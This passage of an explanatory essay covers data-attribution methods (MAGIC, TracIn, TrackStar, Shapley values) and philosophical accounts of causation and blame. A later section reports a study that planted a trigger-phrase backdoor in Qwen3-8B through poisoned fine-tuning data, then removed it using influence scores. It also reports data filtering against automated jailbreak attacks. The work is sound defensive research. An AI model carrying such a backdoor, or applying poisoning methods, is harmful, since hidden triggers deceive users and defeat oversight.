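Removing random subsets would almost never reveal this. If the ten copies are among 1,000 examples, the chance that a random 20% subset contains all ten is about one in ten million. MAGIC's high correlations are strong evidence that it calculates influence correctly, but they don't show that it would predict the effect of removing a group of examples chosen because they are similar.

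### MAGIC on models learning arithmetic

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested the method on language models with 86 and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on web text and four kinds of synthetic arithmetic: worked examples, single-step facts, verbal instructions and computer code. The training problems required multiplying and then adding, while the 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying.

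Differentiating through the full run failed because values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, this made 44.7% of the scores too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth produced usable scores, but their correlations with retraining were 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, neither distinguishable from zero. These weak correlations can't be attributed to nonlinearity alone, because the limited scores are no longer exact derivatives.

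The rankings were much more accurate over short stretches of training. For four 100-step stretches of the larger model's training, the median correlations were 0.99, 0.86, 0.99 and 0.99. For the smaller model, they were 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps at one batch size, but 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. Even the accurate rankings did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between rankings of the same blocks of text was at most 0.09.

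They also measured how much the query loss varied when they removed different random 1% subsets in each stretch.

| Stage of learning | Query loss | Typical effect of removal | Effect relative to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0.342 | 0.00027 | 0.08% |
| Skill appearing | 0.101 | 0.00023 | 0.22% |
| Skill forming | 0.0067 | 0.000077 | 1.1% |
| Skill present | 0.00055 | 0.0000061 | 1.1% |

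The effect of removal fell by a factor of 44, but the loss fell by a factor of about 600, so the effect relative to the loss rose. When an answer is nearly certain, a relative change in loss is about the same as a change in log-odds. The falling effects therefore mostly reflect saturation of the query, rather than the data ceasing to matter once the model had the skill.

Removing whole kinds of data gave more stable results than ranking individual blocks. Lee and colleagues started from the model at the point where the skill appeared, removed one kind of arithmetic data and continued training, with three seeds for each kind. The model solved 148 of the 200 test problems when they removed an equal amount of random data instead. It solved none without worked examples, which share the test's format, 126 without single-step facts, 139 without code and 144 without verbal instructions. The small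 losses for code and verbal instructions could be due to redundancy, since both teach the same operations as the worked examples. Removing the two together would be a better test, because each may make up for the other's absence.

### A practical sequence of tests

Only two of the tests work without retraining the model. An example that ranks near the top for many unrelated queries is probably an outlier. If an example's score changes greatly with the damping or the checkpoint, the score is too unreliable to explain the result of removing that example.

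1. **Repeat over seeds.** Train several models on the full data to find $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the query loss between runs. Detecting a removal effect of size $\Delta$ at three standard errors takes about $18(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ independent runs with the example and as many without it. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 and $\Delta$ is 0.01, that is 450 of each. With only 50 of each, the standard error is 0.01, so finding no effect doesn't rule out an effect of 0.02.
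2. **Remove the single example.** Compare the average change, and the change in variance, with the results of removing random examples. Where possible, also reduce the example's weight slightly with all random choices fixed. If the score claims to be a derivative and fails even this test, it is a bad estimate.
3. **Remove its near-duplicates too.** Compare the result with the sum of the single removal effects and with the removal of a random group of the same size. A group effect much larger than the sum suggests redundancy, or saturation of the query.
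4. **Measure log-odds as well as loss.** This helps to separate the two. If each single removal clearly lowers the log-odds but barely changes the loss, the query is saturated. If single removals change neither and the group removal changes both, the examples are redundant.

| Single removal | Removal with near-duplicates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds fall, loss barely changes | Log-odds fall by about the sum of the single effects | Saturated query |
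| Neither changes | Both change much more than with a random group | Example redundancy |
| Neither changes | Neither changes more than with a random group | Bad estimate or feature redundancy |
| Large changes in both directions, averaging near zero | Any | Too few runs, or an effect on the variance |

The third row is the hardest to interpret, because a search for near-duplicates can't find different data that support the same answer. It can help to test a second query that has only one of the cues, such as the film review that contains "dull" but not "one star". If the retrained models fail on this second query, the deleted data did teach the model something, and the retrained models kept their answer to the original query because of the other cue.

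## Can an influence score still explain what a model does?

When a retrained model keeps its answer because another cue is available, it is tempting to conclude that the deleted data never explained the answer. The argument has three steps:

1. To explain an output by a training example is to say that the output depended on the example, so that the model would have produced something else without it.
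2. If an example is redundant, or the loss is saturated, retraining without the example gives nearly the same output.
3. The example therefore doesn't explain the output, however high its influence score.

Retraining experiments confirm that many examples can be removed in this way, so the argument succeeds if explanation requires dependence. Philosophers have long known of cases that count against this.

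### Two sufficient causes

Suppose two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, and either one alone would have killed him. He would still have died if only one had hit him, so his death didn't depend on either bullet individually. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that the "but-for" test fails in such cases, because it counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it.

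Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, describes a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were sufficient together. By itself it wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned stove could also have started one, and it wasn't sufficient, because it needed flammable material nearby. Mackie's account normally also requires that no other sufficient set was present, so it doesn't count either bullet as the cause of death. He thought people would hesitate to call either one the cause, and that we are free to adopt a rule that counts both.

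Later accounts adopt such a rule. One defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Each bullet qualifies, because it is enough to kill when combined with ordinary facts about hearts, and those facts aren't enough without it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead test whether the effect depends on a candidate cause while other facts are held fixed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) compares the two approaches. Halpern and Pearl's older definitions let us suppose that the second bullet missed, in which case the death depends on the first. Halpern's newest definition lets us hold facts fixed only as they actually were, so only the two bullets together count as a cause. He suggests calling each part of such a cause a cause too.

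The ten identical copies fit this pattern if we specify the output to be explained as a query loss below 0.001. The loss starts at 0.5 and each copy divides it by four, so five copies are enough to bring it below 0.001, but four are not. Any copy therefore completes a sufficient set with four others, which makes every copy a cause of the low loss, even though removing just one would still leave the loss below 0.001.

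Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of degree. If at least $k$ other things would have to change before the effect depended on the candidate, its degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. For the ten copies, the degree depends on how precisely we describe the output:

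| Output to explain | Copies needed | Does removing one copy change it? | Responsibility of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss below 0.2 | 1 | No | 1/10 |
| Loss below 0.001 | 5 | No | 1/6 |
| Loss below 0.000001 | 10 | Yes | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.001, the ten degrees of responsibility add up to 1.67, so they aren't shares of the credit, which would add up to 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that degrees of responsibility don't behave like probabilities.

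Ideal TracIn assigns nearly all the influence to the early copies, because the first five had already brought the loss below 0.001 and left little for the other five to reduce. This is a reasonable description of the training run, but the same ten copies in any other order would have produced the same model.

So a redundant example can be a cause, and requiring that its removal change the output is too strict a test. But a high score doesn't show that an example is a cause, because the score can also come from a very large gradient or a shared answer format. To show that the example is a cause, a researcher would have to find a set of training data that produces the output with the example but not without it. Even a genuine cause may explain little of what a model does. If thousands of sentences each help teach a model that Paris is the capital of France, naming one of them leaves out most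 of the explanation.

### Explaining by groups

One response is to explain the output by a group of examples. The ten copies together pass even the but-for test, since removing them all returns the loss to 0.5. Because duplicates can replace each other, Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measure the importance of subsets that the researcher defines in advance.

The researcher has to know which examples belong together. Removing every review that contains "dull" won't change the output if the model can still rely on "one star", so that group fails the but-for test. A larger group may pass, but it can be too large to be useful. Removing the whole training set would change almost any output, so pointing to the whole set doesn't explain any particular one. A useful explanation needs a small group whose removal changes the output, and there may be several such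 groups.

### Sharing the credit

Shapley values give each example or group a share of the total effect. Let $v(S)$ be the result of training on a set $S$ of groups, out of $K$ groups in all. The share of group $i$ is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

which is what the group adds on average when the groups join in a random order. No other rule satisfies four conditions:

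- The shares add up to the total.
- Interchangeable groups get equal shares.
- A group that never changes anything gets nothing.
- The shares for a combination of two outcomes are the same combination of the shares for each.

In the film-review example with two separate groups of reviews, the "dull" reviews lower the loss by 0.686 if they come first and by 0.007 if they come second. Their share is the average, 0.347, and the "one star" reviews get the same.

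The calculation assumes that every combination of groups gives a meaningful result, including the empty combination, where the model is trained on no data. Brandsæter and Glad usually set that model's prediction to zero, but they note that the average response may be a better choice. Computing exact shares also requires a result for all $2^K$ combinations of $K$ groups, which is 1,024 for ten groups and over a million for twenty, so researchers estimate the shares from random orderings of the groups instead.

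The shares also don't show how the groups interact. If the model needed both groups of reviews to lower the loss at all, each group's share would still be 0.347, but removing either group would undo the whole improvement. In the original example, removing one group makes almost no difference.

### Stating the counterfactual

A researcher can also say exactly which change a score is meant to predict. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that influence is undefined until the researcher has chosen a behaviour $B$ to measure, a change to make to the training example, and a training process that follows the change. The influence of example $k$ on query $q$ is then

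$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k)-B(q;\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the actual model and $\theta_k$ is the model that the changed process produces. The common methods make different choices:

| Method | Change to the example | Training process |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Extra weight | One more step |
| TracIn | Extra weight | Steps added up along the run |
| Influence function | A tiny extra weight | Settling at a nearby optimum |
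| Removal effect | Removal | Full retraining |

Li and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They used logistic regression, for which they could calculate the effects almost exactly, so any disagreement came from the choices, not from estimation error. They repeated the comparisons on CIFAR-10 with a small neural network. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

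| Comparison | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Query loss or soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Query loss or margin over the strongest rival | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Query loss or raw score of the right class | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Removal or extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Removal or extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| One step or five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One step or influence function | 0.043 | 0.058 |

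The soft margin and the log-odds both rise whenever the loss falls, so both give the same ranking of single examples by their exact effect on a query as the loss does. Switching from loss to log-odds does change the sizes of the effects and how they add up.

The last row shows the most important disagreement. The examples that would help most in one more training step were almost unrelated to the ones the fitted model depended on most, so a method can identify one group accurately and be useless for identifying the other.

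In the small network, removing examples and giving them extra weight produced unrelated rankings of their influence. For about 90% or more of the examples, one method showed that the example helped and the other that it harmed. This would happen if the network hadn't finished training, the non-convergence gap described earlier.

Stating which counterfactual a score measures prevents people from comparing scores that measure different things, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If the training set contains ten copies of an example, removing one and retraining has almost no effect. Finding out what the copies taught the model requires measuring the effect of removing all ten together.

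### One more training step on a large model

The difference between one more training step and retraining affects how to interpret one of the largest tests of fact tracing. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, a web text collection with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages.

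The attribution method TrackStar compares gradients at the end of training. It rescales each gradient by the typical size of its entries, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, and gives less weight to components that many queries share, such as those from the wording of the question. It then divides each gradient by its length and takes the dot product.

Chang and colleagues traced 5,415 facts. Retraining such a large model with texts removed was impractical, so they used the tail-patch scores described earlier. They trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved text and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then averaged this rise over the ten highest-ranked texts for each fact.

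They searched a separate set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, labelled with the facts they state, and C4 itself. For comparison, they used BM25, which matches words, and Gecko, which compares the meanings of texts. The table shows how often at least one of the top ten texts stated the fact, and the average rise in percentage points.

| Texts | Wikipedia: fact stated | Wikipedia: rise | C4: fact stated | C4: rise |
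|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sentences that state the fact | | 0.52 | | |
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

TrackStar's texts raised the probability most, even though for about half of the facts, none of its top ten texts stated the fact. Chang and colleagues conclude that the texts that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's prediction.

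A low influence score can show that one more training step on an example would barely change the finished model, but it doesn't measure how much the model originally learned from that example. Suppose a model learned a fact from a single sentence, which raised the answer's probability from 1% to 99%. Retraining without the sentence would lower the probability by 98 percentage points. One more step on the sentence might raise the log-odds by 0.1, which at 99% adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

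Saturation of the answer shrinks the rise by the same proportion for every text, so it can't explain why TrackStar's texts did better than sentences stating the fact. But those sentences are also at a disadvantage when the model already knows the fact, because it predicts much of their wording well and a training step on them corrects little.

The results for known and unknown facts fit this explanation. For facts the model got wrong, sentences stating the fact raised the probability by 1.10 points, or 77% of TrackStar's 1.42. For facts the model got right, such sentences raised the probability by 0.32 points, or 46% of TrackStar's 0.69. The two sets of facts may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

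TrackStar also has an advantage in this test because it ranks texts by their gradients at the final checkpoint, where the test's step starts. But its scores don't simply predict the effect of that step, because it divides gradients by their length, which discards information about how far a step would move the model. Even so, this division raised the average gain from 0.35 to 0.65 points in a simpler version of the method, which Chang and colleagues attribute to reduced noise.

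Many of TrackStar's texts supported the answer indirectly. When the question was the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top text gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. When it was the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, Addis Ababa, the top text was about another man named Alemayehu who was active in Ethiopian politics. Such texts could have taught the model a general association between names and places. Other texts look like noise, such as a podcast about comics when the question was where Cadillac was founded. The one-step test can't show which of these texts the model's answer depends on.

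For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top texts stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the fact's entities. Both kinds of text were less common for facts that occur 10,000 times or more. This is partly because some questions were faulty, such as one about the country of a place called "City". Chang and colleagues suggest that saturation is another reason, since the model may learn common facts early in training and have very small gradients for them by the end.

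They didn't test this explanation. Dividing each gradient by its length should correct for a gradient that is small overall, but it can't help when only the words stating the fact are saturated, because the rest of a long passage then determines the gradient's direction. Repeating the search at earlier checkpoints would be a good test, because texts that state the common facts should rank higher there if saturation is responsible.

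### Uses that don't need a complete explanation

An influence score can help find mislabelled data without showing whether a single example changed a single answer. It only has to rank bad examples near the top, where someone can check them or remove them as a group. Li and colleagues tested this with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had wrong labels. They ranked the images by their estimated harm to performance on 5,000 correctly labelled images, measuring that performance in three ways. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.198 for a random ranking.

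| Method | Loss | Raw score of right class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

When TracIn used the raw score, 83% of the images in the top tenth of its ranking had wrong labels. Removing that tenth and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 1.1 points when TracIn used the loss. Removing random images lowered accuracy. The scores are useful here, but the best measure depends on the method.

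Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor in the language model Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 taught it to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. Another 500 contained the trigger in a harmless context and kept their correct answers. The attack worked 81% of the time.

Removing the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by the answer's raw score cut the attack's success rate to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% from removing the 500 poisoned examples. About 84% of TracIn's selection was poisoned, and the roughly 80 poisoned examples that remained were evidently too few to sustain the attack. The three other methods each selected 500 examples of which at most about 24% were poisoned, and removing them left the attack nearly as successful as before. Redundancy is a natural explanation, since at least 380 poisoned examples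 remained.

Influence scores can also help to filter training data. *Follow the Gradient* tested this on Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, by removing the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses and then fine-tuning three small models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack got each model to comply with harmful requests, averaged over three runs. For the last column, an AI judge chose the data to remove by rating the safety of each example's content.

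| Model | All data | Gradient filter | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The models largely kept their performance on other tasks. The gradients came from a different model, Qwen 3 0.6B, so the scores didn't need to explain how the particular models the researchers later trained behaved.

Gradient similarity works well for choosing examples to delete, because identical examples get identical scores and deleting many examples at once tends to remove them together. This is a drawback when choosing data to keep, and it may be why choosing the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random in the earlier data-selection experiment.

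Scores can also suggest hypotheses. In one mathematics subset of Tulu 3, the filter was more likely to remove examples containing error messages from failed Python code. The researchers suggest these examples may be an overlooked source of unsafe behaviour. To test this, they propose removing only those examples, retraining, and measuring whether attacks succeed less often. This could provide causal evidence, which the ranking alone can't.

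### Paying data owners and assigning blame

Suppose two publishers own the same article, and either copy lets a model answer questions worth $100 to its developer. If the developer pays each publisher for the effect of removing its copy alone, neither gets anything, although removing both copies would lose the developer $100. Under ideal TracIn, the money goes to the publisher whose copy happened to come first in training. Shapley values would give each publisher $50, which seems fairer.

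But if one publisher submits nine copies and the scheme treats every copy separately, that publisher gets $90 and the other gets $10. Counting each publisher once restores the equal split, as long as nobody can pose as several publishers.

The right payment rule depends on what the payment is for. A developer deciding whether to license one more dataset needs to know what it adds to the data already available, which is close to the effect of removing it from the full training set. Deciding how to divide revenue among contributors is partly a judgement about fairness. First-order influence scores are a poor basis for either decision, since the scores of a group's examples can add up to a tiny fraction of the group's effect.

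Blame also depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the responsibility they should expect to have, given their knowledge. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

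Suppose an attacker plants enough poisoned data to create a backdoor and thinks there is an even chance that another attacker has done the same. The first attacker's responsibility would be 1 if they acted alone and 1/2 if they didn't, so their degree of blame is 0.75. It stays at 0.75 even if there was a second attacker and removing the first attacker's data would leave the backdoor in place.

In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, the legal scholar Richard Wright (2021) draws a related distinction between what caused a harm, who is legally responsible for it, and who must finally pay. A high influence score is at most evidence about causation. Many of the examples that the gradient filter removed from Tulu 3 were ordinary arithmetic and programming exercises, and the people who wrote them had no reason to expect that the exercises might make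 a model less safe.
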